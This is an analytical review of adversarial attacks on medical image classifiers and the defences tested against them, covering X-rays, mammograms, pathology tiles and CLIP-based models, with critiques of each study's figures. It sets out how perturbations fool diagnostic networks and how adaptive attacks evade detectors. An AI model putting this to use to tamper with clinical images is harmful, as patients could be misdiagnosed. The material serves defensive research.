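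Having only two classes should make a cancer classifier harder to attack than a ten-class digit classifier, if everything else is equal. Ma and colleagues trained chest X-ray classifiers with two, three and four classes and attacked them with FGSM perturbations of about a third of a grey level. Accuracy fell to 16.3%, 10.1% and 3.0% respectively. The classifiers with more classes were less accurate to begin with, but they also kept a smaller share of their original accuracy (17%, 11% and 4%). *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) also found that medical models with many classes lose more accuracy than those with two.

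Accuracy before the attack affects the reported fall in accuracy, because a classifier that starts at 99% can fall further than one that starts at 76%. The units of ε also affect the result. If researchers measure ε in standard deviations of the pixel values, the same ε allows a larger change in a high-contrast image of a digit than in a low-contrast scan.

*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) gives the most direct comparison of medical images and everyday photographs. It used attacks to push a network's internal features away from their normal values, and the features of medical images moved more easily. This supports Ma and colleagues, although the test measured features and not wrong diagnoses. Undefended medical classifiers fail at changes too small to see, but it is much less certain whether they are more fragile than classifiers of everyday photographs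 with the same image size, network and attack.

### Large networks and steep loss surfaces

Ma and colleagues attribute this fragility mainly to developers using networks designed for ImageNet on much simpler medical tasks. To support this, they plotted how the loss changed as they moved individual images in two directions, one computed from the classifier and one from surrogate models, by up to eight grey levels each. The loss rose very steeply around medical images and stayed nearly flat around everyday photographs. They also found that the features in a middle layer of the network looked simple for medical images and complex for photographs.

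A steep loss surface is nearly the same thing as fragility, because attacks work by finding small changes that raise the loss sharply. The plots also don't show that large networks cause the steepness, since Ma and colleagues used one network design throughout.

Rodriguez and colleagues varied the network, training a five-layer convolutional network and four ResNets with 8 to 50 layers on chest X-rays, skin photographs and OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section. All five networks were between 95% and 97.5% accurate before any attack. The table gives their accuracy under PGD. The paper's ε values are probably in grey levels.

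| Network | Chest X-rays, ε = 1 | Skin, ε = 0.1 | OCT, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network | 88.4% | 92.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 15.1% | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 7.1% | 38.2% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.4% | 41.8% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8% | 43.6% | 36.1% |

Rodriguez and colleagues advise clinics without expertise in defences to choose the smallest network that performs adequately. The advice is easy to follow, but the evidence that a network's size determines its robustness is mixed. ResNet-8 resisted attacks better than the deeper ResNets, but ResNet-20, ResNet-32 and ResNet-50 show no consistent order. The largest gap is between the five-layer network and the ResNets, which differ from it in design as well as size. The table also shows each dataset at the ε where the gap between the best and worst network was widest, so the typical gap is smaller. The order changed after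 adversarial training, when ResNet-50 resisted best on the OCT scans and ResNet-8 on the other two datasets.

### Texture, standardised images and small datasets

Ma and colleagues also attribute the fragility to the images themselves. Their saliency maps showed that in some medical images the network responded strongly to much larger areas than it did in photographs. They suggest that rich biological texture draws the network's attention to tissue unrelated to the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more sensitive pixels to change. They consider this only a partial explanation, because some everyday photographs also have complex textures.

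The maps of Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the network matters at least as much as texture. On the same datasets, the small network's maps concentrated on the relevant anatomy, while those of ResNet-50 spread into areas unrelated to the disease, a difference that texture alone can't explain. Both teams show example images but don't measure how often the pattern occurs.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a study of malaria microscopy, repeats earlier claims that standardised images, backgrounds that resemble the foreground and scarce labels make medical classifiers more vulnerable. Standardisation is a plausible cause because, if every image has nearly the same layout and brightness, a network has to base its answer on small differences, and a perturbation can be as large as those differences. Testing this would require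 training the same network on more and less standardised versions of the same images.

The evidence that small datasets make classifiers fragile is weaker. Kovalev and Voynov found no clear relation between the number of training tiles and the success of their attack, though the attack was rather weak. In Ma and colleagues' study, the classifier with the least training data, 18,438 skin photographs, resisted FGSM better than the one trained on 75,397 retinal photographs. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the classifiers performed different tasks.

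### Fine detail in mammograms

An image's low frequencies carry its coarse structure, such as the overall brightness of a mass, and its high frequencies carry fine detail, such as sharp edges, specks and grain. *Understanding the robustness of deep neural network classifiers for breast cancer screening* (Oleszkiewicz, Makino et al., 2020) tested which frequencies two mammogram classifiers at New York University depend on. The classifiers, trained on a collection of 229,426 exams, read mammograms about as well as radiologists. One processes all four views of an exam together, and the other picks out suspicious areas of a single view and analyzes them in more detail.

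The team removed the coarse structure from the test images, removed the fine detail, added random noise, or cut each image into 64 squares and shuffled them. Any large enough change might hurt a classifier, so they also added random noise of the same total size as each of the other changes. The table gives the AUC, with the result for the matching noise in brackets.

| Change to the image | Four-view classifier | Close-up classifier |
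|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Only fine detail left | 0.54 (0.69) | 0.59 (0.72) |
| Only coarse structure left | 0.77 (0.78) | 0.87 (0.77) |
| Squares shuffled | 0.60 (0.70) | 0.70 (0.78) |
| Strong random noise | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The strong noise had a standard deviation of 1,600 on a scale of 4,095, or about 100 grey levels in an 8-bit image. Both classifiers still ranked the images better than chance. None of these changes was adversarial, so the experiment does not estimate how the classifiers would perform under PGD.

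Removing fine detail hurt the classifier's performance, though less than removing coarse structure did. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues traced part of the loss to calcifications, which are harder to see in a blurred image. The close-up classifier did worse on blurred images than on sharp ones even when it was trained on blurred images, so the missing detail must have contained useful evidence. They therefore argue that a mammogram classifier should be sensitive to blurring, whereas researchers who work with everyday photographs usually want classifiers to be insensitive to it.

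The follow-up, *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, checked whether radiologists use the same detail. Ten radiologists read 720 exams, each blurred at a level chosen at random from nine, and no radiologist saw the same exam twice. Five networks read every exam at all nine levels. The researchers fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of blurring from the difficulty of each exam and the habits of each reader.

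Blurring made both radiologists and networks worse on calcifications. On soft tissue lesions, such as masses and distortions, it made the networks worse but hardly affected the radiologists. Networks trained on blurred images separated soft tissue cancers from other exams about as well as before, so the original networks had been using detail they did not need. Pooling the two kinds of lesion would have made the networks and radiologists appear equally sensitive to blur.

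Seven radiologists also marked up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring only the area outside the marks harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. The researchers suspect that networks rely on the borders of lesions, but a border should lie inside or next to the marked region, so this explanation fits their result poorly. The set contained only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, too few to draw a firm conclusion.

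A network that relies on faint detail all over the breast would be easier to attack. FGSM and PGD can change neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which adds fine grain that affects the network but that a radiologist ignores. The New York team did not attack its networks, so nobody has yet measured how much of their fragility comes from relying on such detail.

### Easy to attack and easy to detect

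Ma and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that perturbed medical images were easy to recognise from the features that the classifier computed for them. A simple detector trained on the features from the second-last layer separated clean from perturbed images with an AUC above 0.98 for every dataset and attack. Another detector, which measures how closely an image's features resemble those of training images from the same class, stayed above 0.99. In earlier papers, such detectors often scored below 0.80 on everyday photographs. A detector trained on perturbed images from FGSM alone also recognised images from the other three attacks perfectly.

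The team believes that attacks shift a medical network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant areas, which produces features unlike those of any genuine image. In a photograph of a cat, by contrast, the attention stayed on the cat, moving from its ear to its face.

The last layer of a two-class network suggests a further reason. If *h* is the list of features that enters that layer, *w*₁ and *w*₀ are the weights for "cancer" and "not cancer", and *y* is 1 for cancer and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the loss is

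$$\nabla_h J = (p - y)(w_1 - w_0)$$

The first bracket is a single number, so an attack moves the features of every image along the same line, in one direction for cancers and the opposite direction for healthy images. PGD keeps moving the features after the prediction has flipped, until it runs out of steps. The features can end up far beyond those of any real image, which makes them easy for a detector to find. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Kevin Zhou, 2020) proves a similar result about features moving in a fixed direction.

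An attacker can avoid this by stopping earlier. Foote and colleagues' attack did so, and its altered tumour tiles had features close to those of genuine tumour-free tiles. The method in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint* adds a penalty that keeps the features within the normal range during the attack. It evaded several leading detectors on retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Ma and colleagues' result therefore applies to attackers who don't try to evade detection.

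### Vision transformers on tissue slides

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) reported that vision transformers are far harder to attack than convolutional networks. The study included no breast tissue. The networks sorted kidney tumours into three subtypes and stomach tumours into two, and the team tested each task on 249 patients from a hospital that was not in the training data. The table gives the AUC on kidney tumours under PGD.

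| ε | Grey levels | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| 0.00025 | 0.06 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| 0.00075 | 0.19 | 0.749 | 0.908 |
| 0.0015 | 0.38 | 0.429 | 0.827 |

On stomach tumours, the ResNet fell from 0.782 to zero at the largest of these attack sizes. Network size is also unlikely to be the only cause of fragility, because a convolutional network with more weights than the ResNet was about as easy to attack, while the transformer resisted despite its many weights.

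The team found that the transformer's gradients were consistently smaller. The score shift is roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, so an attacker needs a larger ε to fool the transformer, but can still do so.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues' test at ε = 0.1, about 25 grey levels, confirms this. On 450 kidney tiles, AutoAttack changed 48.7% of the ResNet's answers and 13.3% of the transformer's at ε = 0.0015, and 54.9% and 55.8% at ε = 0.1. Other attacks levelled off at nearly the same figures, probably because they skip tiles the network already misclassifies. If so, the networks had labelled about 55% of the tiles correctly, and AutoAttack changed all of those answers at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.0015, the transformer would have kept about three quarters of its correct answers.

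The team gave the larger perturbation size little weight because a person might notice it. They based this on one doctor's view of three tiles, which put the threshold for noticing at ε = 0.13 for perturbations made on the transformer and 0.19 for those made on the ResNet. An attacker could use any size below that threshold, but the experiment tested none between 0.4 and 25 grey levels.

#### Why later transformers collapsed

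The pathology foundation models that the universal pattern disrupted were also vision transformers, and one fell from 97% to 12% accuracy. That attack allowed changes of 20 grey levels, over 50 times the largest size in the table above. Transformers failed in both studies at 20 to 25 grey levels, so the two agree when we compare changes of similar size.

The type of attack is a less likely explanation. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* also tested a separate perturbation for each tile, which is closer to what Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues did, and accuracy fell from 97.37% to zero. Attacking with one fixed pattern for all tiles is harder, so it can't be why the foundation models looked weak.

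Training could still matter. The foundation models learned from unlabelled tissue tiles, whereas Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained their transformers directly on labelled tumours. Separating the effect of training from that of ε would require attacking both kinds of model at the same series of perturbation sizes. One result from breast images is already a warning. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the transformer that compared current and earlier mammograms fell well below chance under a perturbation of a little over one grey level, crafted on a different network.

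### Scanners and hospitals

Classifiers also fail without being attacked. Staining varies between laboratories and colour reproduction varies between scanners, and a network can learn these differences along with the disease. The follow-up study from New York cites a skin cancer classifier, approved in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks with melanoma. The classifier's false-positive rate rose by 40% in external testing.

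Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 pathology models on 20,400 lymph node tiles from the Camelyon collections. From each model's features, a simple classifier could tell which hospital a tile came from with a balanced accuracy (the accuracy averaged over hospitals) of 91% to 100%. It could tell tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99%, so every model encodes both the hospital and the tissue type.

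To see whether the hospital or the diagnosis matters more, Grisi and colleagues measured each tile's distance to the nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and to the nearest tiles with the opposite diagnosis from the same hospital. The hospital matters more when the second distance is shorter. This was true of 12.9% of tiles for Virchow2, which did best on the typical tile, and 99.3% for Hibou-L, which did worst. Models that did better on the typical tile lost less accuracy in tests of classifiers that could use the hospital as a shortcut.

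Such differences usually do less harm than an attack. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a study of 5,478 prostate MRI exams in which models' AUC fell by an average of 0.05 on images from another manufacturer's scanner. On kidney tumours, PGD lowered the ResNet's AUC by 0.53 with changes of less than half a grey level.

The linear formula for transfer, Δ*s* = ε*mn*(2*q* − 1), explains the difference. Here *q* is the share of pixel values that a new scanner, rather than an attacker, happens to change in the damaging direction. If the scanner alters every value by ten grey levels, which anyone could see, and *q* is 50.5%, the score falls by 0.6, and a cancer scored at 95% still gets 91%. An attacker who changes every value by one grey level in the damaging direction lowers the score ten times as much.

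Training can raise *q*, however. If most of the cancers in the training data came from one hospital, the network may learn weights that follow that hospital's staining. With *q* at 55%, the same scanner would lower the score by 6.0, and the network would give the cancer a probability of 4%, as it would under a perfect one-grey-level attack. Such errors affect every patient from the new hospital in the same way, and a developer can estimate them by testing on images from hospitals not used in training. These tests do not reveal the worst case, because an attacker chooses a change that ordinary scanning would almost never produce.

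Still, reducing one kind of error can reduce the other. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, retrained ten foundation models to ignore differences between scanners and stains. Before retraining, Phikon-v2's features for Camelyon slides fell into groups that partly matched the hospitals and did not match the presence of tumour at all. After retraining, the reverse was true, although it had used no slides from those hospitals.

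All ten models also did better on a standard benchmark of adversarial attacks, with the average score falling from 35.3 to 26.2 (lower is better). Among the original models, though, resistance to hospital differences was only weakly correlated with resistance to attack (rank correlation about 0.2). Phikon was one of the two models most dependent on the hospital, but its attack score (32.2) was slightly better than that of GenBio-PathFM (32.7), the least dependent. UNI2-h had the best attack score of the ten original models (31.0), but the universal pattern reduced its accuracy to 12%.

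## Experiments with defences

Filiot and colleagues set out to make pathology models less sensitive to differences between scanners, and the models became more resistant to attacks as a side effect. Other teams have worked on defences directly, mostly by retraining the classifier on perturbed images, checking each new image for tampering, or trying to undo the tampering before the classifier runs. Hospitals can also protect the image files without changing the classifier.

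### Training on perturbed images

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the most damage allowed:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here E is the average over the training images, and δ is a perturbation that changes no pixel by more than ε. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss on each image, and the developer chooses the weights to minimise the average of those maximum losses. Developers can't compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with a few PGD steps on each image, then adjust the weights to classify the result correctly. With seven steps, a common choice, each adjustment takes about eight gradient calculations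 instead of one.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Suppose cancer images are on average half a grey level brighter than healthy ones at each of thousands of pixels. An ordinary classifier can add up these small differences into useful evidence. An attacker who can change each pixel by one grey level can reverse them all, so adversarial training pushes the weights on those pixels towards zero. The classifier then loses that evidence on clean images too.

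A Yale experiment allows an estimate of this loss of accuracy on clean images for mammograms. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) retrained the group's mammogram network on batches of half clean and half perturbed crops. The network correctly labelled 66.61% of a test mixture of clean crops and their perturbed copies. After a detector removed the perturbed copies, the network labelled 70.36% correctly. The detector made no mistakes on this mixture, so 70.36% must be the retrained network's accuracy on clean crops. Both percentages correspond to whole numbers of crops if the test set had 560 crops, as the group's earlier figures imply.

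| Test images | Standard network, correct of 560 | Retrained network, correct of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 428 (76.4%) | 394 (70.4%) |
| Perturbed, ε = 0.004 | 134 (23.9%) | 352 (62.9%) |

The retrained network classified 34 fewer clean crops correctly than the standard one, but 218 more perturbed crops. Retraining therefore improves overall accuracy only if an attacker perturbs more than about 13% of the images (34 out of 252). The true threshold is probably higher, because Joel and colleagues seem to have tested both networks on the same perturbed crops, which they would have made by attacking the standard network. An attack computed on the retrained network would probably reverse more of its answers.

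Martínez-Martínez and colleagues attacked each of their retrained mammogram networks separately, which is a fairer test. At most perturbation sizes, ordinary adversarial training beat standard training by no more than five points. Their method adds a penalty when the network produces different outputs for the clean, contrast-altered and perturbed versions of one image. It performed best up to ε = 8, beyond which every method fell below 40% accuracy.

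They suspect ordinary adversarial training helped so little because large mammograms are hard to attack. The training perturbations may have been too small, at about a twenty-seventh of a grey level per pixel if ε is a total (Euclidean) size. The standard network stayed above 50% accuracy until ε = 5, which is 33 times the training value of 0.15. Training on almost invisible changes would probably teach a network little about resisting changes as large as ε = 5.

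### Robust features for mammograms

Hao and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by adding a term to the loss. They call the method adversarially robust feature learning. They retrained a VGG16 network on the 4,346 Pittsburgh mammograms and, separately, on the 5,202 mammograms in CMMD, 9,548 images in all. Their main version mixes equal numbers of clean images and images perturbed with seven PGD steps at ε = 0.01, about two and a half grey levels. The loss for each image is

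$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_{\text{robust}}, \qquad L_{\text{robust}} = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(|f_{ij}\cdot y|\big)$$

*L*cls is the usual classification loss, and *f*ᵢⱼ is the value at one position in the *H* × *W* grid produced by the last convolutional layer. The label *y* is +1 for cancer and −1 otherwise. The team set λ, the weight of the new term, to 10. They wanted this term to reward features that correlate with the diagnosis.

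The printed formula can't do this. Since *y* is always +1 or −1, |*f* · *y*| equals |*f*|, so the term rewards large values in the last layer whatever the diagnosis is. It may still help training, but not for the reason the team gives.

The table shows the AUCs, averaged over five test rounds. The team compared its method with three others. TRADES penalises differences between a model's outputs for clean and perturbed images, MIRST trains on perturbations of several sizes, and DSBN rescales the network's internal values separately for clean and perturbed images.

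| Training | Pittsburgh, clean | Pittsburgh, attacked | CMMD, clean | CMMD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.692 | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.415 |
| Perturbed images only | 0.617 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.437 |
| Half clean, half perturbed | 0.657 | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.663 |
| Half and half, with the new term | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.673 |
| TRADES | 0.637 | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
| MIRST | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.644 | 0.648 |
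| DSBN | 0.541 | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.555 |

Training on perturbed images alone failed on CMMD, where the network ranked even clean images worse than chance. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that adversarial training needs very large datasets.

On the Pittsburgh images, the AUC under attack rose from 0.596 to 0.678 with the new term, but the results without it varied by about 0.09 between test rounds. The team also seems to have picked λ = 10 because it gave the best test AUC on these same images. CMMD is the fairer test, and there the term added only 0.01, well within the variation of 0.03. Nearly all the improvement came from mixing clean and perturbed images. The significance tests don't establish that the term itself helps, because they compare the full method with training on perturbed images only.

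The test attack was also very weak. The team used ε = 0.0001, a hundredth of the size used in training, so that nobody could see the changes, but a change of a full grey level would also have been invisible. In the other Pittsburgh experiment, which used pairs of current and earlier exams, ordinary adversarial training left the AUC close to chance under attacks of slightly more than one grey level. It is unknown whether the new term would do better against attacks of that size.

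*Safe Breast Cancer Diagnosis Resilient to Mammographic Adversarial Samples*, a 2024 workshop paper by Hao, Arefan and colleagues, presents the same work with the same AUCs, so it is not an independent confirmation. It releases the code and corrects a probable misprint in the first version, which subtracts the new term for perturbed images instead of adding it. Subtracting the term would reward small values in the last layer.

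### Robust training for tissue

The strongest robust-training result for tissue comes from brain tumours. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* uses data from 303 patients and seven classes. Its training method needs no labels for individual tiles. It perturbs a tile so that its features move away from those of other tiles from the same slide and patient, then adjusts the network to bring them back together. The table compares this method with the same kind of training without perturbations, for networks trained from random weights.

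| | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | PGD at 8/255, no defence | PGD at 8/255, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 83.1% | 66.4% | 5.5% | 57.2% |
| Patients (of 60) | 54 | 46 | 2 | 46 |

The gain is impressive because a perturbation of eight grey levels is large, but without an attack the defended network misclassified eight more patients than the undefended one. The attack may also have been weaker than the size of the perturbation suggests, because it pushed the features away from their original values without aiming at a wrong diagnosis. At four grey levels, the defended network even classified one more patient correctly than it did with no attack.

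*MorphGen* (2025) trained a cancer classifier to use the shape of the tissue, without relying on adversarial training. The classifier kept a higher accuracy than competing classifiers under PGD attacks at three strengths.

The evidence for defences on breast tissue is poor. *Adversarial robustness enhancement in deep learning-based breast cancer classification* (Doss, Gunasekaran and colleagues, 2025) reports test accuracy on the invasive ductal carcinoma tiles of 80% before any attack, 92% under an FGSM attack and 79% after adding a defence against such attacks. An attack should not raise accuracy, so these figures probably don't describe the same tiles, and they can't establish that the defence works. A classifier that always answered "not cancer" would score about 72% on that collection.

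Adversarial training also prepares a network only for the kind of change used in training. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) used an image generator to make subtle, natural-looking changes to chest X-rays. After adversarial training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.54 against these changes, compared with 0.57 to 0.60 against conventional attacks. A clinician's reading of the altered X-rays stayed the same in 95.9% of cases.

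### Recognising a perturbed image

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to stop perturbed images from reaching it. Joel and colleagues compared five detectors. Two were networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, trained to separate clean crops from perturbed ones. The other three were simpler classifiers that used features from a DenseNet-121. The team trained all five on images made with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does, and tested them on FGSM, PGD and BIM images. The table gives the detectors' accuracy on mammograms at ε = 0.004.

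| Detector | FGSM | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| Logistic regression | 70.4% | 75.6% | 69.8% |
| Support vector machine | 67.9% | 74.4% | 68.7% |
| Random forest | 58.8% | 67.1% | 61.7% |

These are the percentages of all images, clean and perturbed, that the detector classified correctly. Half the images were clean, so guessing would score 50%, and the random forest did little better on FGSM images. The ResNet-50 was less reliable on brain scans, scoring between 73% and 90%.

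By a standard rule of thumb, a detector that raises no false alarms on 560 clean crops could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.5%. In a screening programme that takes 40,000 images, that would mean up to about 200 false alarms.

The detectors also did worse on smaller perturbations. Joel and colleagues are not very worried about this, because smaller perturbations do less damage. On mammograms, though, their earlier attack at ε = 0.002 cut the classifier's accuracy to 28%, and they published percentages for the detectors only at perturbations at least twice that size.

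A detector can reject perturbed images, but it doesn't recover their diagnoses. With the ResNet-50 in place, reported accuracy rose from 50.18% to 76.43%, which is the network's accuracy on clean crops. This is because the detector had discarded every perturbed crop, and someone would still have to read the discarded crops.

#### Checking whether the answer is stable

Some detectors test whether the classifier's answer survives small changes to the image. *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric for Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Breast Histopathological Images* (Fernandes, Krivic and colleagues, 2022) applies this test to breast tissue. The method hides parts of the image in many combinations to find which ones most affect the answer. The confidence score then measures how consistently the classifier keeps its answer when those parts change.

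They attacked eight classifiers with Meta-RS, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps the useful ones, having learned from practice which changes to try. Every original image scored at least 0.8 and every attacked image scored less, giving a detection rate of 100% with no false alarms for this one attack method. If the team chose 0.8 after seeing the scores, the threshold would probably not separate new images as well. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Breast Cancer Diagnostic Systems Using Attribution-based Confidence Metric*, a second presentation of the work, reports the same result.

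A simpler version adds random noise and measures how much the probability changes. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tested it on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. They added noise to each image eight times, took the median change, and flagged the image if that change was more than two standard deviations of the change noise caused in clean images. On average this caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The average detection rate ranged from 93.1% for FGSM to 95.6% for PGD. They excluded failed attacks, which is reasonable, and images that the classifier had misclassified before the attack.

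Each iterative attack stopped as soon as the classifier's prediction changed, so the attacked images were only just on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Noise can easily push such an image back across it. Attacks that ran for a few more steps would be harder to detect.

In the earlier linear example, changing each pixel value by about half a grey level lowers the predicted probability of cancer from 95% to 50%, and changing it by a full grey level lowers it to 4%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, the strength that worked best overall in the experiment, typically shifts the score by 0.03 × 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 0.12. At 50%, that is enough to flip the answer back about half the time. At 4%, the probability barely moves, so the answer stays confident and wrong. Deep networks are nonlinear, so noise affects them more than this, but the attacker can still respond by making a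 larger change to the image.

### Repairing images for vision-language models

Because retraining a large vision-language model takes a lot of computation, much recent work tries to protect these models without changing their weights. The survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides defences into those that change the model during training, those that adjust it for each test image, and those that leave its weights unchanged.

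Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Calibrated Consistency Can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, built a defence that does not change the model's weights. It adds a perturbation of up to four grey levels to every incoming image, to move the features away from where an attacker may have pushed them. The perturbation steers the features towards the caption that seems most likely and away from its closest competitor. The defence then averages the answers for two slightly different copies of the image.

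They tested it with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on 16 datasets, including PatchCamelyon. The table gives the PatchCamelyon accuracies under a ten-step PGD attack. TeCoA is an earlier method that retrains CLIP on perturbed photographs, and the test-time counterattack is an earlier defence that Liu and colleagues extended.

| Method | Clean | Attack at one grey level | Attack at four grey levels |
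|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no defence | 52.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 50.0% | 48.2% | 20.5% |
| Test-time counterattack | 52.7% | 52.9% | 47.4% |
| Liu and colleagues' defence | 54.4% | 70.0% | 44.2% |

A classifier that always answers "tumour" scores 50% on PatchCamelyon, and CLIP barely beats that on clean tiles. None of these models can detect cancer, so a defence has no useful accuracy to protect. TeCoA could get its scores of 50% and 48% by giving almost every tile the same answer.

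The 70% accuracy is far above the accuracy on clean tiles, probably because of the attack. The undefended model's accuracy of 0.1% is possible only if the attack used the true labels, and reversing every answer would score 99.9%. The perturbation therefore contained information about the label, so a defence that pushes each image back against it can score well without recognising any tissue. When Liu and colleagues guided their defence with CLIP's own answers to the clean tiles, accuracy under attack fell to 47.5%.

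The breast ultrasound results have the same weakness. BioMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, was 40.4% accurate on clean images, 0% under attack and 31.9% with the defence. More than half of the images show benign lumps, so always answering "benign" would score higher than all three.

Later papers have found limits even on everyday photographs. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that the test-time counterattack gives limited protection when PGD runs for 100 steps instead of ten. According to *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), fixed-strength defences stop working when the attack is stronger than their developers expected.

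### Attacks that allow for the defence

*FPT-Noise* (2025), another test-time defence, was evaluated on the assumption that attackers have the model's weights but do not know about the defence.

Most of the good results above assume, explicitly or not, that the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't know what defence the hospital runs in front of it. This is a strange assumption, since someone able to steal the weights could probably also find out about the defence.

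An adaptive attack drops the assumption. To beat a detector, the attacker changes what PGD tries to maximise:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y) - c\,D(x+\delta)$$

*D* is the detector's score for tampering, and *c* sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. PGD searches for a change that fools the classifier and keeps *D* low. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many noisy copies. If the defence repairs the image, the attacker computes gradients through the repair.

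A defence that stops only attacks unaware of it may just steer PGD in an unhelpful direction, while harmful perturbations remain. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attackers later broke most of the defences that had seemed to work. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) makes the same point about test-time defences. In medical imaging, the feature-hiding attack on retinal photographs and chest X-rays evaded several leading detectors.

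Adversarial training is easier to test fairly. The whole defence is in the weights, so ordinary PGD on the retrained network already accounts for it.

| Defence | Attacks used in the test | Did the attack allow for the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, new loss term | PGD | Yes, if they attacked each retrained network, but at a tiny ε |
| Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, robust training | PGD, 20 steps | Yes |
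| *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training* | PGD and two similar attacks | Partly; it aimed at features, not the diagnosis |
| Joel and colleagues, detectors | FGSM, PGD, BIM | No |
| Fernandes and colleagues, confidence score | Meta-RS | No |
| Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, noise test | FGSM, PGD, BIM, DeepFool | No |
| Liu and colleagues, image repair | PGD, Carlini–Wagner | No |

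Liu and colleagues describe some of their attacks as adaptive, but their attacker has no access to the test-time steps. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among their method's strengths, but they did not try to craft one.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against every attack up to a certain size. The program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

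Cohen and colleagues proved how far an attacker must move the image to change that vote. For two classes, the safe distance is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33.

The proof uses the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that label a share *p* of the noisy copies "cancer". That classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's push. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the cancer side, the surface is 2.33 standard deviations of the noise away from the image, and the attacker must move the image that whole distance to change the vote. Any other classifier with the same *p* requires at least as large a push.

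With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58. This is a Euclidean distance over the whole image, so a perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by 0.58/√150,528 ≈ 0.0015, or about 0.4 of a grey level.

| Share of noisy copies that agree (*p*) | Safe distance *R* at σ = 0.25 | Spread over 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
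| 75% | 0.17 | 0.11 grey levels |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.21 grey levels |
| 99% | 0.58 | 0.38 grey levels |
| 99.9% | 0.77 | 0.51 grey levels |

An attack that changes every value by one full grey level has a total size of 1.52. Guaranteeing safety against it at σ = 0.25 would require fewer than one noisy copy in a billion to disagree. The developer would need much stronger noise, although σ = 0.25 is already 64 grey levels.

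On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was 67% accurate on clean photographs, and on 49% it was both correct and provably safe up to a distance of 0.5. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44%. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, because the eye or the network can average over neighbouring pixels. Averaging helps less with a speck of calcium that covers only a few pixels. Strong random noise clearly hurt the New York mammogram classifiers, but they had not been trained on noisy images.

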